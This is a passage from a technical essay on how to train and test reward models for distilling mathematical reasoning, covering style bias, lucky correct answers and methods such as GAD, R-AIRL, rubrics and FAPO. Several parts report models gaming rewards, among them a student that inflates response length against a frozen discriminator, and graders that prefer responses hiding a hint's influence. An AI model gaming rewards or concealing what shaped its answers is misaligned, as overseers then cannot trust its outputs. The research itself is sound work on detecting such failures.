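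In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model based on Qwen3-4B with the standard Bradley-Terry loss and tested it on the same benchmark. It was right 91.3% of the time when style favored the better response, 74.4% when the styles matched and 41.3% when style favored the worse one. To correct this, they made surface edits to the better responses before training. During training, they measured how much these edits changed the reward gap and gave less weight to pairs with large changes. Accuracy when style favored the worse response rose to 50.0%. The benchmark mixes chat, safety, code and mathematics, so the effect on a reward model for mathematics alone could be smaller.

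In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025), Xu, Dong and colleagues had a model write 16 solutions per math problem, used a reward model to pick one, and then repeated the selection with the problem statement deleted from the reward model's input. Average accuracy on four problem sets was 64.4% without selection, 66.5% with the full input and 66.1% without the problem statement. With a weaker solver and a Llama-based reward model choosing among eight solutions, the figures were 24.8%, 35.2% and 32.2%. Deleting the problem statement reduced the gain from selection in this second setup from about 10 points to about 7.

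The paper's title claims more than these results show. A written solution usually repeats the problem's numbers, so a reader can often reconstruct the question and check the arithmetic without seeing the problem. The reward models also used the problem when they had it. When Xu and colleagues paired solutions with the wrong problems, the accuracy of the solutions selected by the Llama-based model fell to 24.0%, slightly below the accuracy without selection. Still, the results show that a reward model can do much of its ranking by checking whether a solution is internally consistent, and many lucky solutions would pass that check.

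In *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) compared responses that came from the same model and gave the same answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors option B, and collected cases in which the hint changed a model's answer. For each question, they paired a response that admitted the hint's influence with one that did not mention it. GPT-4o, prompted to act as a reward model, scored the response without the admission higher in 63% to 71% of comparisons, excluding draws.

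This experiment measured faithfulness, and neither response was necessarily sound. Deferring to a professor is a poor argument, so a strict grader of validity might also mark down a response that admits to it. Length may explain part of the preference, since always choosing the shorter response would select the unfaithful one 69% to 82% of the time. Even so, the answers were usually wrong, and the response that presented its answer as the result of ordinary reasoning tended to be preferred.

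### Whether teachers deserve the top place

The top comparison also relies on the teacher's correct answers being sounder than the student's. *Distillation Traps and Guards* gives one reason to doubt this, because it found that teachers often favor wrong traces over correct ones. Small students wrote 16 traces for each question, and the researchers measured the probability that larger teachers gave each trace, relative to the student's own probability. On mathematics, the teachers favored a trace with a wrong answer over one with a correct answer on 22% to 39% of questions. On MMLU-Pro, the share was about 28% for two Gemma teachers and 47% to 50% for three Qwen teachers. The highest share was 66%, for the largest Qwen teacher on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions.

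These figures may partly reflect length, because the measure adds up a term for every token and the attempts varied in length. Students wrote all the attempts, so the results are stronger evidence against using a teacher's probabilities as a grade than against ranking the teacher's own answers at the top.

A developer can check the assumption by having experts read correct teacher and student answers to the same questions. If the experts found flaws in 10% of 200 teacher answers and 30% of 200 student answers, the estimated difference would be 20 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 8 points. If the difference is close to zero, the top-level labels contain no information about which answer is sound, and a better reward model would not help.

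If the teacher does reason better, five tests can show whether the reward model has learned to recognize better reasoning or something else. All five should use questions outside the model's training data.

### Match pairs for length and format

One check is to measure the reward model's accuracy again on only the pairs in which the teacher's and the student's correct answers have nearly the same length, number of steps and layout. A fall from, say, 88% to near 50% would mean that the model had relied on these features.

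In an extreme case from *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a simple preference model with four hand-built features chose the output of chat-trained models over that of their base versions in 86% of pairs. The figure was 51.6% among the 904 pairs with equal numbers of citations, so the preference model had mostly been counting citations. Ties and sample sizes also need reporting, because 856 of the 904 pairs were ties, each counted as half a success, and the preference model still chose the chat-trained output in 38 of the other 48.

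A good result rules out little beyond the matched features. When Sun and colleagues asked four models for single paragraphs of at most 100 words, a classifier still identified the author 93.0% of the time, compared with 96.3% without the limit. With plain text and no formatting, its accuracy was 91.4%. Shuffling the words of ordinary responses left accuracy at 88.9%, so much of the signal was in the choice of words.

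### Swap the styles

Rewrite the teacher's solution in the student's style and the student's solution in the teacher's, without changing any step. This separates what a solution argues from how it reads. In an invented example, the reward model gives these scores:

| | Teacher's style | Student's style |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's steps | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Student's steps | 1.7 | 0.5 |

The original gap between the teacher's and student's scores is 1.5. Changing only the style moves the score by an average of 1.25, and changing only the steps moves it by 0.25. Style therefore accounts for five-sixths of the gap, which is a bad result. Another warning sign is that the preference flips when the styles are swapped. The student's solution in the teacher's style scores 1.7, well above the teacher's solution in the student's style.

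The model that does the rewriting has its own style, so it should rewrite all four versions, including the two that keep their original style. Rewriting may also fix a mistake unnoticed. The DynaCF researchers avoided free rewriting for this reason, using fixed rules and discarding any edit to mathematics or code that changed a number. Rewriting can also fail to hide the author. Sun and colleagues had another model paraphrase every text, and a newly trained classifier still identified the source more than 91% of the time. A developer should train such a classifier on the rewritten answers to confirm that the styles have been swapped.

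Smaller edits are also useful, because the student could learn to make them during reinforcement learning. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) tried several on five process reward models. Adding steps that only restated earlier ones raised Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's score by more than 10% on 47.6% of solutions. Math-Shepherd, another of the models, was more sensitive to reordering, which had the same effect on 32.8% of solutions. Human readers rejected 11.3% of a sample of the reorderings, mostly because a step now came before something it depended on, so these edits need checking too.

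Some reward models pass tests of this kind. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that preferences on its benchmark held after paraphrasing, and that classifiers using only style identified the better response at most 65% of the time. But a reward model can ignore style without reliably checking logic. The two process reward models in *Reward Under Attack* (2026) were largely unaffected by rewording, yet they detected logical faults inconsistently.

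### Plant an error and keep the answer

One test is to make one step of a sound teacher solution invalid and keep the final answer. In the marble question, for example, "divide 16 and 64 by 16" could become "cross out the 6 in 16 and 64". The author, the answer and nearly all of the wording stay the same, so a large drop in the score would suggest that the reward model detected the error, while a score that barely changes would be a bad result.

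Inserting an error into a teacher's solution can lower its score simply because any edit can make the text less typical of the teacher. Scoring each solution with a harmless edit of the same size shows how much of the drop comes from editing alone. If errors lower the score by an average of 0.30 and harmless edits lower it by 0.25, only 0.05 of the drop is due to the errors.

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ran a version of this test on a reward model that scores each token. They changed a number or an operator in a correct GSM8K solution, kept the answer, and looked for the sharpest fall in the reward. In the best case, the sharpest fall was within seven tokens of the error 86.1% of the time, compared with about 56% by chance. They had trained the reward model on deliberately corrupted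 expert solutions, so its training data included similar errors. If a reward model gives only one score per response, the test can't show where the error is, but it can show whether the score falls.

The test should include invalid methods that happen to give the right result, such as crossing out digits, because no later line contradicts them. Changing a number usually makes a solution contradict itself, and the findings of Xu and colleagues suggest that reward models are good at detecting contradictions. People should also check that the altered solutions still read naturally. Shihab and colleagues reviewed 200 of their own corrupted solutions and found that 98% kept the original tone and formatting, although those errors changed the final answer.

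### Compare sound and flawed answers by the same author

One test takes pairs of correct answers that the student wrote to the same question, one sound and one lucky, and measures how often the reward model scores the sound one higher. Experts or a carefully checked judge model must label the reasoning, but this test comes closest to how the reward model will be used, since reinforcement learning scores only the student's own rollouts. An accuracy near 50% is a bad result, even if the same reward model ranks teacher answers above student answers 94% of the time.

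With 200 pairs, the 95% margin is about 7 points, so an accuracy of 55% would not be distinguishable from chance. Hard questions are the best source of pairs because lucky answers are more common there. It also helps to calculate how often the shorter answer is the sound one. If choosing the shorter answer is right 65% of the time, a reward model with 65% accuracy may have learned only to prefer shorter answers.

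The same pairs can show what the top level of the ranking contributes. One can train a second reward model on the same answers without the teacher-above-student term in the loss, then compare the two models on these pairs. If the full model is no better at telling sound student answers from lucky ones, it has learned nothing about soundness from that term that it can apply to student answers. This takes far less compute than running reinforcement learning with both models.

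A good result can also stop holding as the student changes. Reinforcement learning favors whatever the reward model overrates, so lucky answers from late in training may be harder to detect than early ones. Repeating the test on pairs from later rollouts would show whether they are.

### Remove or change the question

One check is to repeat the earlier comparisons with the question deleted from the reward model's input, since recognizing an author doesn't require the question. If teacher answers still beat student answers 88% of the time, the reward model is probably comparing the texts' style or internal consistency. This result would be a warning, not proof that the model learned authorship, because many invalid steps are visible in the solution itself.

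Changing the question while keeping the solution gives a clearer result. For example, the question can ask for the probability of drawing a marble that is not red, which is 3/4, while the solution still arrives at 1/4. Every line of arithmetic is still correct, but the solution no longer answers the question, so its score should fall sharply. A score that stays about the same is a bad result. The reward model that Xu and colleagues examined most closely would probably do fairly well on this test, because on GSM8K, replacing the numbers in a problem changed its scores more than deleting the problem did.

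## Other ways to compare teacher and student answers

If a reward model has learned to recognize who wrote an answer instead of whether its reasoning is sound, changing the comparisons it trains on may help. Other researchers with teacher responses but no reliable judge have used alternatives to the three-level ranking. Some grouped all student answers together below the teacher's, some allowed ties, and some counted the student's correct answers as equal to an expert's. On the marble question, these choices determine how training treats a student that divides by 16, one that crosses out the 6s, and one that answers 1/3.

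### Teacher above every student answer

The simplest comparison ignores whether the student's answer is correct. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, call their version Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD). A reward model, called the discriminator, learns to score the teacher's response above the student's, while the student learns to write responses that score higher. With $D$ for the discriminator's score, $y_T$ for the teacher's response and $y_S$ for the student's, the objective is

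$$\max_{\text{student}}\ \min_{D}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma\big(D(y_T)-D(y_S)\big)\big].$$

The expression in brackets is the Bradley-Terry loss. The discriminator lowers it by widening the gap between the two scores, and the student raises it by closing the gap. After a warm-up that includes fine-tuning on teacher responses, the student generates eight responses to each prompt. GRPO updates the student with $D(y_S)$ as the reward, and the discriminator trains on the same responses, each paired with the teacher's response.

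Sound, lucky and wrong student answers all get the same label, "worse than the teacher's", but their scores can still differ. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, derive the score that an ideal discriminator would give:

$$r^*(x,y)=\log\frac{p_T(y\mid x)}{p_S(y\mid x)}+c(x).$$

Here $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student write response $y$, and $c(x)$ is the same for every response to a question. The score therefore measures how typical a response is of the teacher compared with the student. Correctness matters only if the two models differ in how often they are correct. In an invented example, only three responses to a question are possible:

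| | Sound | Lucky | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probability | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| Student's probability | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Ideal score, with $c=0$ | +0.69 | −1.39 | −0.98 |

The lucky answer scores lower than the wrong one because the student gives it four times as often as the teacher does, but gives the wrong one only 2.7 times as often. If the teacher used the shortcut as often as the student, the lucky answer would score 0 and could rank above the wrong one. Wording also affects the score. If the teacher uses a phrase ten times as often as the student, regardless of the reasoning, that phrase adds $\log 10\approx 2.3$, more than the gap of 2.1 between the sound and lucky answers.

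Chi and colleagues tested GAD on chat prompts, with GPT-5-Chat as the teacher. GPT-4o scored each response and its own reference answer from 1 to 10. The reported figure is the response's percentage of the two scores combined, so 50 means they were equal. On held-out prompts, Qwen2.5-7B scored 48.7 before distillation, 49.2 after ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's responses and 50.8 after GAD. The teacher scored 51.7. Human evaluators also preferred GAD's responses in most comparisons.

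The Bradley-Terry loss worked better than a cross-entropy loss, which classifies each response separately as the teacher's or the student's. With a 3-billion-parameter student, the Bradley-Terry loss scored 48.9, the cross-entropy loss 47.9, and fine-tuning alone 47.5. This may be because comparing responses to the same prompt cancels out the prompt's difficulty.

These scores reflect helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail in chat, not reasoning. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, tried GAD on mathematics with GPT-5.2 as the teacher and Qwen3-4B as the student. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose only from 24.2% to 27.5%. When the teacher instead gave each student solution an overall score, accuracy reached 62.5%. The researchers suggest GAD's discriminator could tell the weak student from the teacher so easily that its scores barely distinguished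 one student solution from another.

*SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps GAD's comparison but drops the discriminator. It collects one response per prompt from the untrained student, labels it worse than the teacher's, and trains the student on these pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. SODA matched or beat GAD's published chat scores in 15 of 16 settings. For a 7-billion-parameter student, training took about 4 hours instead of 40.

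SODA assumes that the teacher's response is always better. Chen and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for students of around 72 billion parameters or more, but in mathematics it can fail for much smaller ones. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the 8B teacher got 81% of GSM8K problems right and the fine-tuned 3B student got 80%. If their errors were independent, both answers would be correct in 65% of unfiltered pairs, and 15% of pairs would rank a wrong teacher answer above a correct student answer. The 15% figure would be lower in practice because errors usually cluster on the same hard problems. Even so, training on most pairs would push the student away from its own correct solutions, many of which use sound reasoning.

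### Frozen and co-trained reward models

GAD keeps updating its discriminator while the student trains. To test whether this matters, Chi and colleagues trained a discriminator on responses from a fixed student and then froze it. After about 300 steps of reinforcement learning against this frozen discriminator, the student was gaming the reward with responses of up to 1,300 tokens, while the teacher's averaged about 330. With the co-trained discriminator, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

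The formula for the ideal score suggests an explanation. When the student starts using a phrase that is common in the teacher's responses, $p_S$ rises, and an updated discriminator stops rewarding the phrase, but a frozen one continues to. The frozen discriminator also has little basis for scoring very long responses, because neither the teacher nor the student produced many of them while the discriminator was being trained.

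Updating the discriminator reduced the growth in response length but did not prevent it. On the held-out chat prompts, the 7B student's average response grew from 345 to 414 tokens and the 14B student's from 322 to 439, even though Chi and colleagues considered length when choosing which saved version of a model to report. Some of the gain in chat scores may come from this extra length, because the judge's instructions mention level of detail.

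The three-level ranking also uses a frozen reward model, so the student can still drift towards correct answers that the reward model scores too highly.

During co-training, a discriminator that sees only the student's latest responses can forget mistakes that the student made earlier and may make again. Ma and colleagues therefore fill half of each discriminator batch with earlier comparisons, drawn from a pool of the latest 4,096. The student still learns only from fresh responses.

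They tested two students with three judge models on four sets of chat prompts. Averaged over the prompt sets, the change added 1.0 to 2.0 points to GAD's scores, and all 24 comparisons favored it. In one run, the discriminator's accuracy on fresh responses fell below chance once, compared with six times under GAD. A gain of 1 to 2 points is small enough for the choice of judge to matter. For the same Qwen student, GAD's lead over ordinary fine-tuning was 0.1 points according to one judge and 1.9 according to another. Like the original GAD experiments, these tested only chat.

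In SODA, replacing the student's original responses with new ones partway through training lowered the score of a 3B Qwen student from 49.2 to 48.5 or 47.8, depending on when they were replaced. Chen and colleagues argue that the improved student's responses were no longer clearly worse than the teacher's, so the label "worse" became less accurate. A co-trained discriminator faces the same problem if it labels every student response as worse.

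A developer could co-train the reward model for the three-level ranking without new teacher calls, using the stored pseudo-labels to mark fresh student answers as correct or wrong and the stored teacher answers to fill the top level. Keeping older student answers in the training data would also be sensible. These experiments don't show whether co-training would improve reasoning, and the labels would still rank a sound student answer below a sound teacher answer.

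### Allowing ties

A comparison without ties must call one answer better even when both are equally good. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, use a critic that can also output "tie". The critic is a language model that reads a question and two answers, one from an expert and one from the student, reasons about them and picks the one it takes to be the expert's. A single model plays both student and critic, and reinforcement learning trains it in both roles at once. In the mathematics experiments, the rewards were:

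| Critic's output | Student's reward | Critic's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Tie | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| Picks the student's answer | 1 | 0 |

If the two answers are indistinguishable, the critic earns an average reward of 0.5 by guessing and 0.55 by calling a tie. Picking an answer has a higher expected reward only when the critic is more than 55% sure which one is the expert's.

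The critic receives the answers but not the student's reasoning trace. In the mathematics experiments, the expert's answer also came without reasoning. For the marble question, the critic would compare 1/4 with 1/4, so a sound student answer and a lucky one would both tie with the expert's and earn 0.6. The wrong answer, 1/3, would earn 0 if the critic detected it. With a perfect critic, this is an outcome reward on a different scale, so it doesn't distinguish lucky answers from sound ones.

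On DeepMath, a set of varied mathematics problems, a 7B student trained with the method reached 57.5% accuracy. The best alternative without an answer checker reached 49.3%, and reinforcement learning with a checker reached 66.2%. The critic is therefore useful when nobody can check answers automatically, but in mathematics a checker is better.

Cai and colleagues have too little evidence to call the tie option crucial, as they do. Removing it lowered the 1.5B student's accuracy from 41.3% to 38.6%. Each figure has a standard error of 1.9 points, so the difference is only about as large as its own standard error if the two results are independent. After 150 steps, the critic called a tie in about 70% of its outputs. Removing the store of past answers lowered accuracy further, to 35.4%. Without it, the student cycled through tricks that the critic had forgotten, and the critic eventually output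 only ties. Ma and colleagues tried to prevent this kind of forgetting.

Ties would also suit full solutions. In the earlier example of easy problems, nearly nine in ten pairs of correct teacher and student answers did not differ in soundness. If $d$ is the teacher's score minus the student's, a reward model can learn from a tie through the loss

$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(d)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-d),$$

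which is smallest at $d=0$. A tie therefore pulls the two scores together, whereas the three-level ranking pushes them apart.

Someone must still decide which pairs are ties. Using a critic trained like the one above would bring back the source shortcut, because full solutions reveal much more about their author than short final answers do. If the critic assigned a 90% probability to one solution being the teacher's, it would get more reward by picking that solution than by calling a tie, even if both were equally sound.

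### Matching student answers on the teacher's side

Fanconi and colleagues argue that labeling all expert traces as good and all student traces as bad teaches a reward model to recognize style. Their method, Reasoning Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (R-AIRL), instead treats the expert traces and every student trace whose final answer matches the expert's as positive examples. The negative examples are the remaining student traces and deliberately corrupted expert traces. Because each set includes both expert and student traces, the reward model can no longer infer the label from the source alone.

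For GSM8K, a program corrupts the traces by flipping arithmetic operators, changing numbers or swapping the final answer with an earlier result. For MMLU-Pro and the medical questions of MedReason, a language model writes plausible reasoning that leads to a wrong option. The reward model trains alongside the student and can score a response once at the end, every 15 tokens or at every token.

The appendix tests the argument about style by training a 3B student on GSM8K with different splits. The third column gives the chance that the reward model scores a correct response above a wrong one. The last column gives the accuracy gain, in points, when the reward model picks one of 16 responses instead of one being picked at random.

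| Examples for the reward model | Student's accuracy | Correct above wrong | Gain from picking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert against all student traces | 31% | 62% | +4 |
| Matching student traces count as positive | 56% | 77% | +8 |
| The same, with changed numbers | 58% | 78% | +10 |
| The same, with swapped numbers | 56% | 84% | +15 |
| The same, with flipped operators | 56% | 85% | +18 |

Moving the matching student traces to the positive side raised accuracy by 25 points. The corruptions made the reward model better at picking correct responses but hardly changed the student's accuracy. Adding all the corruptions to the plain split raised the reward's correlation with correctness from 0.18 to 0.54 and lowered its correlation with format from 0.28 to 0.11.

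These results are the most direct evidence here against placing the teacher above every student answer in mathematics. They are weaker evidence against GAD itself, because R-AIRL classifies traces one at a time, and Chi and colleagues found that pairwise comparisons worked better. However, GAD's gain on AIME was small, which is consistent with these results.

R-AIRL beat fine-tuning on expert traces in 7 of 9 combinations of model and dataset. The largest gains were on GSM8K, where Qwen2.5-7B reached 85.8% with one score per response, compared with 70.1% after fine-tuning. Several gains on the other datasets were within the margin of error, and R-AIRL did worse than fine-tuning for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro and MedReason. Results were less stable when every token was scored. Qwen2.5-7B reached only 38.4% on GSM8K, although Qwen3-4B still reached 89.6%. Fanconi and colleagues attribute the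 instability to the reward model's mistakes on individual tokens, which make the reward noisier.

They also trained the same models with a plain outcome reward, and these were more accurate than the R-AIRL models in all nine combinations, by roughly 1 to 5 points. They treat this as a different setting because it requires an external checker. But R-AIRL already compares the student's final answers with the expert's to sort its examples, and that comparison could serve as an outcome reward. These results therefore give little reason to prefer R-AIRL for training on questions with known answers.

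The learned reward is more useful when no answer is available for comparison. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 responses beat a random pick in 26 of 27 settings. The student that had failed with token-level scores gained the most, from 38.4% to 55.7%, while the student at 85.8% improved to 88.8%. Reward models trained on one task or model also helped select responses for other tasks or models. In the planted-error test, the Llama model's token-level reward located the error to within one token 65.8% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance.

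Unlike the three-level ranking, R-AIRL counts every lucky answer as positive. On the marble question, the student that crosses out the 6s gets the same label as the expert. If someone altered a step in the expert's solution and left the answer at 1/4, the altered solution would be a negative example. The reward model might learn from such examples to penalize invalid steps, but the student's lucky answers train it to reward them.

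Which method is better depends on how often the student reaches a correct answer through flawed reasoning. If 10% of the student's correct answers are flawed, R-AIRL mislabels that 10%, while the three-level ranking places the other 90% below the teacher's answers even though their reasoning is sound. If half are flawed, as on some Olympiad problems, half of R-AIRL's positive examples from the student are mislabeled. A developer who has measured the flawed share could use R-AIRL's split on easy questions and leave the student's correct answers to hard questions out of the training data.

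### Rubrics from teacher-student contrasts

The remaining option is to use the comparison to decide what to look for in a solution. Hong and colleagues give a language model four teacher responses and eight student responses to the same question. It writes between 4 and 12 yes-or-no criteria, with weights from 1 to 5, that aim to capture what the teacher's responses do well and the student's lack. A verifier then checks each student response without seeing the teacher's responses or knowing who wrote the one it is checking. If $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $v_k$ is 1 when the response meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

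$$r=\frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

In their example, the task is to decide whether $n^3+3n^2+2n+1$ can be divisible by 2024. It can't, because the first three terms equal $n(n+1)(n+2)$, which is always even, so the whole expression is odd. One student response factored the expression correctly but lacked the general argument about odd and even numbers. Another invented a derivation and guessed 337. The two responses scored 0.77 and 0.23 under the rubric, compared with 0.70 and 0.55 when each received a single overall score.

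The rubric separated the two responses better, but the first still scored 0.77 without the argument that settles the question, because that argument was worth only 5 of 22 points. A lucky answer could lose equally few points, and a wrong answer can also earn points for coherent steps. Hong and colleagues say that every rubric has a high-weight criterion for a correct final answer, but their instructions require only a check that the response gives the requested answer in the required form. The instructions also rule out criteria that require a match with a teacher's final answer.

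The method raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 24.2% to 65.0%. Most of this gain seems to come from having a strong model read the solutions, since using the teacher's overall score without a rubric already raised accuracy to 62.5%. The teacher also wrote the rubrics and acted as the verifier, so developers can't use this approach if their teacher can't judge solutions reliably.

Two of the paper's ablations are useful for any method that compares teacher and student solutions. Showing the verifier who had written each response lowered accuracy to 61.8%. Giving the rubric writer one teacher response instead of four lowered it to 47.1%, well below the 62.3% reached with only student responses. The criteria based on a single teacher response probably penalized valid solutions that took another route. The three-level ranking could have the same problem if its top answers come from near-identical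 teacher samples.

In a separate comparison, the rubric score ranked correct responses above wrong ones 90% of the time, while the teacher's probability for a response did so only 35% of the time. This comparison measures agreement with the final answer. The closest result on reasoning comes from a run with Qwen3-30B as the teacher, where the student went from meeting 44.6% of the criteria on logical coherence and similar qualities to meeting 58.9%. This increase doesn't show that fewer of the student's correct answers were lucky, because it covers all responses, including wrong ones, and the training rewarded criteria of the same kind.

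### Where each design places an answer

Except for the rubrics, the table shows how the training labels or rewards treat an answer. The learned scores can differ from these, as the ideal discriminator example showed.

| Design | Sound student answer | Lucky student answer | Wrong student answer | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-level ranking | Below the teacher's, above wrong ones | Same as sound | Bottom | Teacher responses and pseudo-labels |
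| GAD (Chi and colleagues), with older comparisons (Ma and colleagues) | Below the teacher's | Below the teacher's | Below the teacher's | Teacher responses and a co-trained discriminator |
| SODA (Chen and colleagues) | Below the teacher's | Below the teacher's | Below the teacher's | Teacher responses and one set of student responses |
| Critic with ties (Cai and colleagues) | Tied with the expert's | Tied with the expert's | Below the expert's | Expert answers and a co-trained critic |
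| R-AIRL (Fanconi and colleagues) | Positive, with the expert's | Positive, with the expert's | Negative, with corrupted expert traces | Expert traces with final answers |
| Contrastive rubrics (Hong and colleagues) | High if it meets the criteria | Lower only if a criterion catches the flaw | Usually low, but can earn points for good steps | Several teacher responses and a capable judge |

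## Using a judge that reads the reasoning

A judge model can read a solution and look for invalid steps. A reward based on its verdict doesn't depend on who wrote the solution, so a student who simplifies 16/64 by dividing both numbers by 16 can score as high as the teacher, and higher than a student who gets the same answer by crossing out the 6s. But the judge's mistakes become part of the reward, and the student can learn to exploit them.

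### Scoring flawed correct answers at zero

The training method in *FAPO* (Flawed-Aware Policy Optimization) adds a third value to the outcome reward. A correct answer with sound reasoning earns 1, a correct answer with flawed reasoning earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −1. The researchers designed it after seeing that about 30% of a 7-billion-parameter model's correct rollouts still had flawed reasoning after outcome training.

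The table compares the two rewards on the earlier group of eight rollouts and on a group from a stronger model.

| Group of eight rollouts | Reward | Sound | Lucky | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sound, 2 lucky, 4 wrong | Outcome | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 sound, 2 lucky, 4 wrong | FAPO | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| 5 sound, 2 lucky, 1 wrong | Outcome | +0.38 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 5 sound, 2 lucky, 1 wrong | FAPO | +0.71 | −0.71 | −2.12 |

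A lucky rollout earns 0 in both groups. The first group's mean reward is −0.25, so 0 is above average and training still makes the lucky rollout more likely. The second group's mean is 0.5, so training makes it less likely.

To find the turning point, let a group of $G$ rollouts contain $n_S$ sound, $n_L$ lucky and $n_W$ wrong ones. The mean reward is $(n_S-n_W)/G$. A reward of 0 is below this mean exactly when sound rollouts outnumber wrong ones, however many lucky ones there are. A developer can move the turning point by giving flawed correct answers $1-\lambda$ instead of 0. Their advantage is then negative when

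$$\frac{n_S}{n_W}>\frac{2}{\lambda}-1.$$

The default is $\lambda=1$. With $\lambda=2$, correct answers with flawed reasoning get the same reward as wrong answers, and a single sound rollout is enough to give them a negative advantage.

With the default, the penalty has no effect on a question that the model never solves soundly. If a group has two lucky and six wrong rollouts, the lucky ones get an advantage of +1.73 with or without the penalty, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the effect of the smaller gap between 0 and −1. Lucky answers are most common on these hard questions. The GRPO variant that skips the division would halve the reinforcement.

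### Whether to tolerate luck early

The researchers deliberately chose a late turning point. They argue that a weak model has few sound solutions to reinforce, and that lucky answers help it reach correct answers more often until sound solutions can replace them. In a first experiment, they gave correct answers with flawed reasoning a reward of −1 from the start. Accuracy on AIME 2024 improved more slowly at first than under the outcome reward, but ended up clearly higher.

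They also sorted questions by how often a model answered them correctly and found that the flawed share was largest on questions it rarely got right. This compares hard and easy questions at one moment, but they treat the groups as stages of learning, which would mean that flaws fade as a model improves. In their own training run, the flawed share did not fall.

FAPO performed best with a setting less tolerant of lucky answers than the default. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the outcome reward scored 32.1. FAPO scored 34.6 when the penalty took effect only once sound rollouts outnumbered wrong ones two to one, 36.8 with the default, and 39.6 when the penalty needed only half as many sound rollouts as wrong ones. The paper lists $\lambda=-1/3$ for the last setting, but its formula gives $\lambda=4/3$, which makes −1/3 the reward for a flawed correct answer. If that reading is right, a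 developer should start by making lucky answers worth slightly less than 0. The comparison leaves out the −1 setting, so the results don't show how much early tolerance is worth keeping.

### Training a judge to find errors

The judge must read every correct rollout during training, so it has to be fast as well as accurate. Small models tend to be too strict. On a test made from the correct answers in ProcessBench, Qwen3-4B caught 97.9% of the flawed ones, but only 69.4% of the answers it flagged had flaws. Many of the faults it flagged were trivial, such as an unsimplified fraction.

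To train a better judge of the same size, the FAPO researchers collected correct answers from various models and had Qwen3-32B mark the first error in each. It did this three times, and they kept an example only if all three results agreed. The small judge then earned 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. When it rightly called a solution flawed, it also lost

$$\frac{|\hat t-t|}{n},$$

where $\hat t$ is the step it named, $t$ is the step with the first error and $n$ is the number of steps. Naming step 7 of 10 when the error is in step 4 therefore earns 0.7. Without this deduction, a judge could earn full reward by guessing "flawed", which would be a lucky answer of its own.

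The trained judge caught 91.4% of flawed answers, and 87.5% of its flags were correct, slightly better than Qwen3-32B on both measures. Using it slowed reinforcement learning by less than 20%. However, the judge is instructed to find the earliest error, not to check whether the answer depends on it, so a harmless slip can be penalized as much as a lucky guess.

Mang and colleagues instead tell the judge what to look for in each problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a ten-point rubric that should accept any valid method. In their example, a proof that four points form a square, one point is for stating a strategy, six are for verifying the necessary properties and three are for drawing the conclusion. The criteria target error types the researchers had found earlier, such as failing to check a condition or stating a result that does not follow from the previous step. Gemini scores sample solutions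 from 0 to 10, and a 4-billion-parameter rubric reward model learns to reproduce the scores. People who reviewed 1,320 of Gemini's scores considered only 12 too high and 7 too low.

Mang and colleagues then tested how well the small model detects correct answers reached through flawed reasoning, treating any score below 10 as a flag. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flaws caught with the share of flags that are right, was 0.693. A general model of similar size, given only a list of error types, reached 0.549, and an existing process reward model reached 0.381. Flaws appeared in 98.2% of solutions that the small model scored 0 and in 17.6% of those it gave the maximum of 10.

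The judge can also read a complete worked solution. Lu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ContextRL* on questions about images. In one, a model gave the correct count of four horses, but it had missed a horse on the left and invented another behind a fence. Given only the reference answer, a 32-billion-parameter judge rejected 50% of correct answers with flawed reasoning like this. Given a worked solution, it rejected 82%, as many as a judge seven times its size.

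The test favored this result because it consisted of answers that the smaller judge had already rejected while reading a worked solution. It also contained no answers known to be sound, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored 100%. The training results are better evidence, with the student averaging 66.7 on eight benchmarks when the judge saw the worked solution and 64.7 when the judge saw only the final answer.

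### Preference pairs from a judge

A judge can also supply the labels for a Bradley-Terry reward model. This keeps the training method of the three-level ranking but drops its assumption about teachers. In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected traces from several model families and kept only those with correct answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 compared pairs of traces for the same question several times in both orders, and the researchers kept only the pairs in which the same trace won consistently. They used the resulting 103,000 pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter reward model. Because both answers in every pair are correct, the model can't lower its loss by checking whether answers are correct.

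During reinforcement learning, the reward is

$$r=r_v\,\big(1-\alpha+\alpha\,\sigma(r_t)\big),\qquad \alpha=0.2,$$

where $r_v$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $r_t$ is the reward model's score. Correct answers thus earn between 0.8 and 1, and no wrong answer can overtake them. The cost is a weak penalty for luck. Suppose $\sigma(r_t)$ is 0.9 for sound traces and 0.2 for lucky ones. In the group with two sound, two lucky and four wrong rollouts, the lucky ones get an advantage of +0.84. With five sound, two lucky and one wrong, they still get +0.06. Only when almost every answer in a group is correct does this reward clearly discourage luck.

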